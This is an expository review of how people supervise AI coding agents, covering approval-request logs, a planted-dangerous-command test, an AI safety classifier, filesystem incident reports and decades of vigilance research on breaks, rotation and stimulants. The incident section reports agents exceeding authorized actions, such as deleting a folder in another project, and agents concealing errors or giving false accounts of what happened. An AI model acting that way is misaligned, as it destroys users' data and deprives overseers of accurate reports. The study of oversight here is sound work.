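People may also treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. They saw a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates in both cases, but were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge it.

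Because the work and the error were the same, the label must have caused the difference. The teachers trusted the system without having watched it perform well, as participants in the flight simulations had. Their trust was also selective. General complacency would have reduced corrections of both harsh and lenient errors, whereas these teachers seem to have taken strictness from a machine as a sign of competence. Monash Business School reports that the label widened the gap between how teachers treated harsh and lenient errors by 22%, but a school can't work out from that figure how many wrong grades would go uncorrected without knowing the underlying correction rates.

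The effort needed to correct an error can also affect whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations that were labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. A reviewer may therefore notice an error and approve it anyway, and a log would show the same approval as if she had missed it.

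People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with 516 cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification, then received advice from an AI system and could change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But these participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas someone who reviews an agent's work usually sees the finished output first and may never form her own answer. The study also counted how often people accepted wrong advice, but could not measure how often they would overlook a problem that the AI had failed to mention.

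## Logs, interviews and surveys of people supervising AI agents

Companies that make AI agents can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions during ordinary work, on a far larger scale than any experiment. Their logs rarely record which actions were mistakes, so researchers usually can't tell from them which mistakes supervisors missed. Incident reports, interviews and surveys supply some of this information.

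### How approval requests work

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. The harness can also pause for the user's approval, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares when six widely used harnesses pause.

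The harness follows fixed rules for common operations such as reading and editing files. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask by default before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor do not. Most harnesses compare other commands with a list of patterns to decide whether to allow them, block them or ask. The user can usually approve an action once, refuse it, or grant a lasting permission that stops similar requests.

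The number of requests depends on these settings and the session's length. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, counted 1,435 actions in 50 working sessions from six developers, or about 29 per session. Long sessions can produce hundreds of requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a software practitioner who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". That would be 360 requests an hour, compared with 300 events an hour on a typical slow laboratory watch.

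### What a high approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost every request. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

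How many harmful requests users miss depends on how common such requests are. If refusing a harmful request counts as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm, then:

share refused = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a user approves 97% of all requests. She could be refusing every harmful request and about 2% of the harmless ones, or no harmful requests and about 3% of the harmless ones. If 10% of requests were harmful, she would be approving at least 70% of the harmful ones, but nobody has measured how many of the requests in these logs are harmful.

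Anthropic also points out that users refuse 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. This shows that users don't approve everything, but is weak evidence that they read plans more carefully than other requests. A user may refuse a sound plan because she prefers another design, whereas she has little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that agents took without asking permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could reflect less careful users, better agents or a change in which requests still reach people.

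### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

Anthropic's August 2026 post also describes an experiment with a known critical signal. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

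Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fall of 12 percentage points is close to Teichner's laboratory average of 10, but the refusal rate started much lower than the laboratory detection rate. Five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so time on task cannot explain most of the misses.

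It may not explain the fall either. Testers who had answered 50 requests had worked longer, but they had also had more chances to learn that dangerous requests were rare and that the agent usually behaved well. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who clicked quickly without reading would have reached 50 requests sooner, and may have been overrepresented in the later group. An experimenter could reduce this problem by randomly assigning each tester to see the command at the 10th or the 60th request, and keeping everyone working until the 60th.

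The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether they became worse at recognizing danger or less willing to refuse any request.

Anthropic published the results to support making "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, a separate AI classifier reviews potentially risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the planted commands. Anthropic was more cautious about replacing human review in its earlier post. The classifier had let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorized, and Anthropic said switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

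### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 approved fewer actions individually as they gained experience. The study predates auto mode, so automatic approval in the study means letting the agent act without any approval requests.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
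| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic therefore sees more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder interprets the same data more cautiously, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still interrupt only about 9 of every 100 turns.

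Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the conversations because of privacy limits.

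The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. Reaching 750 sessions between late September and mid-February takes about five sessions a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Following the same people over time would show whether experience changed their behaviour.

Whether the new strategy is better depends on what happens when the user's attention lapses. When an action needs her approval, the agent can't take it until she responds. Under automatic approval the agent keeps acting, and it may do harm before she looks back. But automatic approval also spares her hundreds of routine decisions, which may leave her more attention for the important ones.

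This may be a good tradeoff for actions that are easy to undo. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, appeared irreversible. At that rate, a session of 300 actions would contain two or three. If the harness could reliably identify irreversible actions, requiring approval only for those would protect against the worst lapses without producing hundreds of requests.

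People seem to be less involved in longer and more complex work. In the data from Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by a software analytics company, classified user involvement as low in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns but only 9% of the shortest. But the company measured involvement as a share of the turn's duration, so long turns would score lower even if users gave them the same amount of attention. For example, five minutes of attention is half of a ten-minute turn but only about 5% of a 94-minute one.

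These records show that experienced users sometimes step in, but not whether they watch closely or notice only when something has visibly broken. A controlled trial could test this by randomly assigning people either to approve each action or to watch while actions are approved automatically, then counting how many planted harmful actions each group stopped in time.

Anthropic's later comparison of real sessions doesn't replace such a trial. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But auto mode included the classifier, and users had chosen their own mode. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower that mode's percentage even if it prevented no harmful actions.

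### Incident reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of filesystem misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 descriptions of a weakness. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports.

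In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, often by switching off requests altogether. Such cases are better evidence about why people stop checking than about how well they check, because a user who receives no request can't have a lapse of attention while reading it.

Another 31 reports, some of which are also in the first group, involved requests that gave the user too little information. A request shows the agent's command, but not which files the command will change. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows whatever code that script contains. An alert user could approve a harmful script as readily as a tired user could, so rest breaks would not help. Users would need to see the command's effects or be able to undo them.

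Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers could establish when users became aware of it. But some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible. Noticing a deletion immediately is little help if the files have no backup, which weakens the case for relying on interruptions when an agent can delete such files.

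Users may not learn of an error from the agent's own account. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. Someone who reads only the final summary could miss such an error even if their attention had not declined.

Like crash reports, these cases cannot give a failure rate without a count of uneventful sessions. The 105 reports therefore don't show that users contribute to 36% of all agent failures.

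### What users say about their attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about permission requests could select more than one description of how they handled the requests.

| How respondents described themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
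| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

How carefully they checked also depended on the request. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention if users can recognize a risky request at a glance. The incident reports suggest that they sometimes can't, because a dangerous script may have an ordinary name.

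Familiarity was the main reason people gave for becoming less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Others blamed deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to test whether the code worked without reading any of it.

These accounts describe change over weeks or months of use, not within one watch. Growing trust and habit explain such a change better than fatigue from a single session, and a rest break would probably not reverse it. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the maker of Cursor, Gomes and McPeak also claim that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that long-term use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it, which would lower performance even at the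 start of a session. That paper draws on earlier research and did not test people who supervise agents.

Self-reports probably overstate how carefully people check. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding when asked to explain. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were about as confident when they had left a defect in place as when they had not.

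Li and colleagues questioned 16 people before a trial of a new permission system, and only three said they read requests carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. Because the sample is so small, the share of similar users who read carefully could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 43%. The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so they may not represent developers in general.

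One hurried click on "Always Allow" can remove many later chances to detect a problem. Li and colleagues collected 50 working sessions and identified 291 actions in them that went beyond what the user had previously authorized. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another. When the researchers replayed the sessions with permanent permission for each tool, none of the 291 actions triggered a request, so even a perfectly attentive user would have had nothing to refuse.

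Auto mode approved 285 of those 291 actions in the same test, which seems to conflict with its 89% success against planted commands. The results differ mainly because the studies counted different things as mistakes. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while Li and colleagues counted any action that went beyond earlier permission, including harmless ones. A supervisor's hit rate also depends on whether she is looking for damage or for anything she did not authorize.

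### More code to review

When people spend less time on approvals, they can have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone can review before they join the main project. Teams that adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, which could explain some of the difference. Salerno and colleagues summarize a field study at Microsoft by Murphy-Hill and colleagues that also linked the adoption of coding agents to a lasting increase in completed pull requests.

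An agent can add more code in a single turn than anyone could read in a day. In the data from jellyfishresearch, long turns with little human involvement added an average of about 11,800 lines, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with high involvement. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need almost 24 hours to read 11,800 lines. Some of that code may have been generated files that don't need close reading, and a few very large changes may have raised the average, but teams with many such turns would still have to review selectively.

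Reviewers may already be spending less effort on each change. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues, who found that pull requests written partly by AI were accepted faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people. This could mean that reviewers miss more problems, or that the changes are simpler and contain fewer. Counting how many changes a team later reverses wouldn't settle the question, because a team reverses a change only when someone notices a problem or changes their mind.

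### How many errors are needed to detect a decline

A team that wants to know whether its reviewers are getting worse has to compare hit rates on errors it knows about. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of errors in one period and 75% in the next. The number of known errors needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With hit rates of 85% and 75%, n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.01, or about 250.

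If 1% of outputs contain an error, reviewers would have to check about 25,000 outputs in each period to encounter 250 errors. They would have to check many more if errors were rarer or the decline being measured were smaller.

| Fall in hit rate | Known errors per period | Outputs per period at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | about 70 | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |
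| 85% to 75% | about 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 85% to 80% | about 900 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 |

The time needed for 25,000 reviews depends on the work. At eight seconds per approval, the average in Yan's experiment, they would take about 56 hours. At ten minutes per code change, they would take more than 4,000 hours.

Testing for a vigilance decrement takes even longer, because the test uses only the outputs checked in certain hours. Suppose ten people each check 50 outputs evenly across an eight-hour day, and their manager wants to compare the first hour with the last. The team checks about 62 outputs in each of those hours, so it would need about 400 working days to reach 25,000 for each. By then the reviewers, the agent and the errors would probably all have changed.

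The team could easily miss the decline with a smaller sample. With 2,500 outputs per period, it would expect only 25 errors in each and would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that performance was stable.

These figures also assume that the team knows about every error, including those its reviewers missed. To find the missed errors, someone would have to check all the outputs again more reliably or wait for the errors to cause problems. Planting test items is one way to get enough known errors. The calculation also treats each error as independent. If one careless reviewer handles many of the errors in one period, the hit rate could fall even though nobody has become less vigilant.

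Approval rates can't replace this measurement. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and users wrongly refuse 2% of harmless ones. If the share of harmful requests they refuse falls from 85% to 75%, their approval rate rises only from about 97.2% to 97.3%. A small change in the mix of requests could produce the same rise.

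## Trials of rest, rotation, stimulants and returned manual control

To keep a monitor from missing more signals over time, an employer can give her breaks, move her to other work, or hand an automated task back to her for a while. Some researchers have also tried stimulants. Norman Mackworth tested several remedies with his clock display soon after he measured the decline in detection.

### Mackworth's own remedies

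Norman Mackworth's *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950) includes a trial in which participants watched the clock for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched for another half hour. Shalev reports that detection recovered fully after the break but stayed low in people who kept watching.

Half-hour breaks add staffing costs because someone else has to keep watch. Suppose 12 signals appear every half hour, and a monitor catches 85% of them in her first half hour and 75% in each later one. Over two hours she catches 77.5%, or about 37 of 48. Two monitors who take turns every half hour would catch 85%, or about 41, if every break restored them fully. The participants Shalev describes took a single break, so their results don't show whether people would keep recovering through a whole working day.

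In another trial, participants watched for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour, they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Detection rose sharply when the message arrived, but waiting for it lowered performance overall, so a supervisor who copied this arrangement could do more harm than good.

The encouraging telephone call may have helped because it broke the monotony of the watch, not because of what the caller said. Klein and Feltmate report that an interruption such as a telephone call reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth's warning to expect more signals in a danger zone, described earlier, did not help either. An experiment could test this explanation by comparing an encouraging call with one about something unrelated.

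Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing reduced the decline, and later researchers studied this remedy in more detail. In his amphetamine trial, 24 men each did the two-hour watch both without the drug and an hour after taking 10 milligrams of it. *Stimulant drugs and vigilance performance* (Koelega, 1993) reports that the drug improved accuracy much more than speed and prevented the decline, but did not raise performance above the men's normal best. Mackworth provided no statistical tests, so readers can't judge how much of the difference might have been chance.

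### Average detection and the rate of decline

A remedy can help a monitor catch more signals without slowing the decline in her detection rate. The table shows a hypothetical one-hour watch in which detection normally falls by 12 percentage points.

| | First quarter hour | Second | Third | Fourth | Average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 74% | 70% | 68% | 73% | 12 points |
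| Remedy that raises the level | 87% | 81% | 77% | 75% | 80% | 12 points |
| Remedy that prevents the decline | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | none |

Both remedies raise average detection by seven points, so averages alone cannot distinguish them. With the remedy that raises detection throughout the hour, a monitor still catches fewer signals at the end than at the start, so a manager would still have reason to limit her watch. The remedy that prevents the decline has no effect in the first quarter hour, so it would be of little use to a reviewer who misses many errors from the beginning, like the testers who approved a dangerous command early in a coding session.

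### Rest breaks

Short breaks can also help if they come often enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched for double jumps on a clock while also responding to occasional flashes of light. People who worked without interruption detected fewer jumps over time and responded more slowly to the flashes. Both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. In another early study, people's responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and longer interruptions helped more.

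Stopping for 30 seconds every five minutes takes up about a tenth of the watch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system does during the break. If a document or approval request waits for the reviewer, the break only delays her work. If the system keeps running and nobody else is watching, she misses everything that happens during the break. Someone who catches 70% of failures without breaks would then need to catch about 78% while watching to catch as many overall.

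A break does not always restore detection fully. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* describes an experiment in which about 30 people did three 10-minute blocks of a vigilance task, took a break and then did a fourth. Measured sensitivity was lower in the third block than in the first. In the fourth block, it was still lower than in the first and did not differ reliably from the third.

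The break may still have prevented a further decline. The experiment can't settle this because everyone took the break before the fourth block, so no group kept working for comparison. It is better evidence against assuming that any pause restores a monitor to her starting level. Mackworth's participants had half an hour to recover, and the study of longer and shorter interruptions suggests that length matters.

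How people spend a break may also matter. Florida Tech's *Take a Break!* describes an experiment by Rees and colleagues (2017) on a simulated, semi-automated train control task. They randomly assigned 87 students to six groups to compare break activities, with two 20-minute sessions at the controls. Florida Tech presents the study as support for the common belief that work is easier after a break. But with only 14 or 15 students in each group, the experiment could not reliably rank the activities unless their effects differed greatly.

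Rest is also harder to study in monitoring tasks than in busier ones. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review of research on breaks, explains that detection tasks are less reliable than fast tests because people make few responses in a given time. A researcher can measure the benefit of a five-minute rest quite precisely when people answer a question every second, but needs many more people or much longer sessions when a signal comes only once every few minutes. However, results from the faster tests may not apply to someone waiting for a rare failure.

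Evidence from people who monitor for a living is weaker still, partly because the airport screeners and breast-screening readers described earlier showed little overall decline that a break could reverse. Breaks may be worth having for comfort, since screeners in a simulation felt more distressed without them, but these results don't measure how many more failures people would catch with breaks.

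An employer might also shorten watches because people are slower or more tired towards the end. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a study by Johnson and McMenemy (1989) in which soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes. As the session went on, the soldiers took longer to detect targets and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Their results show why a limit might help, but the one-hour figure is a judgement because they did not compare one-hour and three-hour duty.

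### Switching to another task

A monitor might recover without resting if she briefly does something else. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras tested this in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*. They proposed that people gradually lose hold of the goal of a long task, much as an unchanging image can fade from awareness when someone stares at it. If this explanation, called goal habituation, is right, briefly setting the goal aside and then returning to it should prevent the decline.

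Ariga and Lleras asked 84 people, in four groups of about 21, to do a repetitive visual task for about an hour while keeping some digits in mind. People who recalled the digits only at the end got steeply worse over the hour. Another group switched away from the task twice to deal with the digits, and it was the only group whose performance did not drop, according to the University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011).

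People in both groups had to remember digits, so memory load alone can't explain why only one group declined. If the finding holds generally, two interruptions an hour would be a far less time-consuming remedy than half an hour of rest. Lleras recommended brief breaks for long tasks such as studying or doing taxes, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. That advice goes well beyond the experiment, because those tasks don't involve watching for a rare signal.

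Helton and Russell failed to reproduce this benefit in their 2012 paper *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*. They also tested cues unrelated to the content of the task, which should restore attention if performance declines because monotony makes people disengage. The cues did not give the predicted protection either, and Helton and Russell favoured the view that sustained monitoring depletes mental resources.

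The failed replication makes two momentary switches an unsafe basis for a work schedule, although it doesn't rule out that switching can work, since small differences in the task or timing might matter. The early success with 30-second pauses is consistent with this result, because those pauses were frequent and gave people time away from the task. Together the results suggest that an employer should rely on rest rather than a quick change of goal.

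Rotation, in which people alternate between monitoring and other duties, is more common at work than a momentary switch. It relieves monitors only if the other duties let them recover. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people worked three 12-hour days in a row, doing four one-hour vigilance tasks each day with data entry in between. They became more drowsy, strained and tired within each day and across the three days. The changes were greatest when the data entry was heavy and the vigilance task required comparisons from memory.

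These are changes in mood, so they don't show that heavy data entry made people miss more signals. They are evidence against treating every change of work as rest. A developer who moves from approving an agent's commands to reviewing its code has changed tasks, but she is still looking for errors in its work. An employer could test a rotation by comparing it with continuous monitoring and with rest, keeping the hours on watch the same in each condition.

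### Returning the automated task to the person

People who supervise reliable automation may stop checking it because they trust it, and a break would not necessarily change that. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues tested a different remedy by having people do the automated task themselves for ten minutes. Participants spent three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments, doing two tasks manually while an automated system monitored the engine gauges.

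In the middle of the second session, the researchers switched off the automation for one group, so that participants had to watch for engine malfunctions without its help, and later switched it back on. In a second group, they did this only for participants whose monitoring until then had fallen below a set standard. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

All the groups detected few automation failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Both groups that then had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more failures afterward than before, with the same automation. The improvement appeared in the blocks that followed, which covered up to 40 minutes of further monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether it would last until the next day or how often an employer would need to repeat the manual period.

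The benefit is unlikely to have come from rest, because participants still had all three tasks to do during the ten minutes and had less help than usual. Manual control may have made them check the gauges regularly again, and they may have kept the habit for a while. Alternatively, it may have raised their estimate of how often things go wrong. People have to deal with more malfunctions when they work without automation that usually corrects most of them, so after ten minutes they may expect more failures and look for them more often.

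The two explanations lead to different remedies. If people need practice at checking, they have to do the task themselves. If they mainly need reminding that malfunctions happen, an employer could show them recent failures without switching off the automation. A researcher could compare manual control with ten minutes in which the automation stays on but visibly fails more often.

Returning manual control only to people who perform poorly at monitoring avoids unnecessary manual work, but the employer has to know who is missing failures. In a simulator, the software has a record of every failure, but in an ordinary job, a monitor who misses failures may look the same as one who had none to detect.

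Manual control also reduces the benefit of automation. In this experiment it took ten of the 90 minutes. That may be acceptable for a task that people can do safely and fairly quickly, such as drafting an occasional customer reply. It would be harder to justify for a system that acts faster than people can, or one that an employer introduced because manual work was dangerous. The trial also used a simulation, so it doesn't show how experienced staff would respond to losing automation for part of a shift.

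### Amphetamine, caffeine and nicotine

Stimulant trials most clearly show the difference between raising average detection and preventing its decline. Koelega's review counted how often experiments on three drugs reported each effect. For caffeine, the counts for average detection include some studies that combined missed signals and false alarms into a single error score.

| Drug | Improved average detection | Prevented or reduced the decline in hits |
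|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | 5 of 12 studies, and 3 more under some conditions | 4 of 6 |
| Caffeine | 14 of 23 comparisons, and 3 more under some conditions | 1 of 7 |
| Nicotine | 11 of 17 comparisons, and 2 more under some conditions | 5 of 7 |

Caffeine often helped people detect more signals but rarely changed how fast their detection declined. Koelega could not explain why. Part of the reason may be statistical. When a watch is divided into four equally noisy blocks, the difference between the first and last is nearly three times as uncertain as the average of all four, so a small experiment can detect a higher average and miss a real change in the decline. But studies of amphetamine and nicotine had the same problem and usually still found less decline.

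The counts are a rough guide to how well the drugs work, because they omit the size of the effects and give weak and strong studies equal weight. Koelega chose not to combine the results in a meta-analysis and warned that many of the original statistical tests were inadequate. Nine of the 11 improvements with nicotine came from one type of task, in which people watch a fast stream of digits for three odd or three even ones in a row, so the same benefit may not appear on a slow watch.

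Jane Mackworth's 1965 trial tested 56 women on a one-hour watch. Amphetamine reduced the decline in detection without changing the level at the start. This agrees with Norman Mackworth's finding that amphetamine did not raise performance above its normal best. Both results resemble the last row of the invented example, in which average detection rises only because people don't get worse.

Looking only at the people whose performance declines most can easily exaggerate a drug's benefit. O'Hanlon and colleagues gave 17 men 10 milligrams of amphetamine for a 105-minute watch and found no significant effect on the decline in the group as a whole. Among the men whose performance had declined on a placebo, amphetamine increased detections by 40%. But some of these men may just have had an unlucky placebo session, and would probably have done better the next time without the drug. Hemmerich and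 colleagues note that the vigilance decrement may be clearer in a group's average than in any individual, which makes dividing the men this way even less reliable.

Even small amounts of caffeine may improve detection. Koelega reports that 32 milligrams, about the amount in a serving of cola, improved performance on an hour-long listening task. The benefit can also last for hours. In one overnight experiment, people who took caffeine at 11.15 p.m. did better in sessions that began at 2 a.m., 4.15 a.m. and 6.30 a.m. This is useful evidence for night work, but someone who performs better at 6.30 a.m. than she would have without caffeine can still get worse during the session.

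Caffeine changed the decline in hits in only one comparison, which used a clock test. A dose of 250 milligrams offset the decline whether people started the test 45 or 165 minutes after taking it. A dose of 500 milligrams made performance worse at 45 minutes and better at 165, so a monitor who drinks a lot of caffeine just before a shift could do worse at first.

Caffeine does not help in every experiment. In *Effects of caffeine use and ingestion on a protracted visual vigilance task*, Loke and Meliska (1984) gave 24 students a placebo, 195 milligrams of caffeine or 325 milligrams. Koelega records no effect on hits, false alarms or reaction time. With only about eight students at each dose and a two-minute break halfway through the 90-minute task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

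Counting hits alone can also miss changes in response speed. Baker and Theologus (1972) had people watch two red lights for four hours and report when they moved apart, which happened 20 times an hour. Caffeine made responses faster overall and reduced how much they slowed over time. The study isn't among the seven comparisons in the table because it measured slow responses rather than missed signals.

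Some of caffeine's apparent benefit could come from relieving withdrawal. Regular coffee drinkers tested without their usual coffee may start below their normal performance, and a dose would then only restore it. Koelega found some evidence against this in two studies, where both light and heavy caffeine consumers improved. He also reports that nicotine improved detection in nonsmokers.

The extra hits usually came without more false alarms, which counts against the drugs simply making people more willing to report doubtful signals. But false alarms are often close to zero in these tasks, and they could stay there even if people became slightly more willing to report a signal. Fewer lapses of attention would explain the data at least as well as a better ability to tell signals from non-signals.

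Amphetamine and nicotine can both cause dependence, and amphetamine is a controlled drug in many countries. A few more detections could not justify asking staff in any ordinary monitoring job to take either drug. Coffee is easier to accept, but the evidence mainly supports using it to raise detection, not to justify longer watches.

### Brain stimulation and scents

Hemmerich and colleagues include external stimulation among the factors that can change the vigilance decrement. One form is brain stimulation, in which a device sends a weak electric current or magnetic pulses through the scalp. Their list shows what researchers have considered, but doesn't establish that people who monitor systems should use such a device. A convincing trial would need a sham treatment that feels the same, because people may try harder if they believe the device improves their attention. It would also have to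 report detection early and late in the session separately, for the same reason as a trial of caffeine.

Warm and his colleagues tested a much simpler form of stimulation in the laboratory. They gave people brief whiffs of peppermint or muguet (lily of the valley) during a watch and compared them with people who received plain air. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that both scents made people more likely to detect signals, but did not reduce stress or make the task feel less demanding. A manager who looked only at hit rates could therefore overlook the strain on monitors.

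### Sleep loss and modafinil

Many trials of stimulants test sleep-deprived people, which is a different problem from the decline during a single watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a simulated radar experiment in which detection fell from 100% to 70% as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours. A drug that helps a sleep-deprived person may do much less for a rested person after an hour of monitoring.

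*Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* reports a trial in which 48 healthy young adults stayed awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, each of four groups of 12 took a placebo, 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine or 400 mg of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. All three drugs improved alertness and response speed on a vigilance test compared with the placebo, and none affected recovery sleep.

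The trial shows that modafinil can counter some effects of severe sleep loss, but it did not test whether the drug slows a rested monitor's decline. Some evidence suggests that modafinil also improves attention in rested people, but a higher score on an attention test would not show whether the drug raised performance throughout or prevented it from falling.

Stimulants may also fail to restore a tired monitor's performance to its rested level. In a 1959 experiment that Koelega reviews, people who had been awake for 44 hours did no better with 10 milligrams of amphetamine. A further 15 milligrams at 68 hours improved their detection, but not to its level before they lost sleep. Practice may explain even that improvement, because everyone took the placebo in the first week and the drug in the second.

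Sleep worked better in another experiment, described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*. People who had been awake for 40 hours returned to their normal performance after four hours of sleep, and eight hours were enough after 64 hours awake. An employer who finds that monitors miss more failures on night shifts should check how much they are sleeping before offering them a stimulant. Sleep reverses the loss caused by tiredness, but a well-rested person's performance can still decline during a long watch.

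## Trials of feedback, planted test items, alerts and second reviewers

A reviewer who finds one error in a hundred outputs may have missed others, and usually nobody tells her. Her employer can give her feedback, plant known errors among the outputs, alert her to suspicious items, or have a colleague check the same work. Most trials of these remedies use visual search tasks and try to reduce people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. A remedy that works in these trials may not slow the decline in detection over a long watch.

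### Feedback when errors are rare

Although feedback reduced the decline in Norman Mackworth's experiments, feedback after every item can make people less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets at low and medium prevalence. Sensitivity did not differ reliably between low and medium prevalence, but the criterion for reporting a target was stricter at low prevalence, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. This shift was about 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every item than in studies that gave none, though the estimate of that difference is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86).

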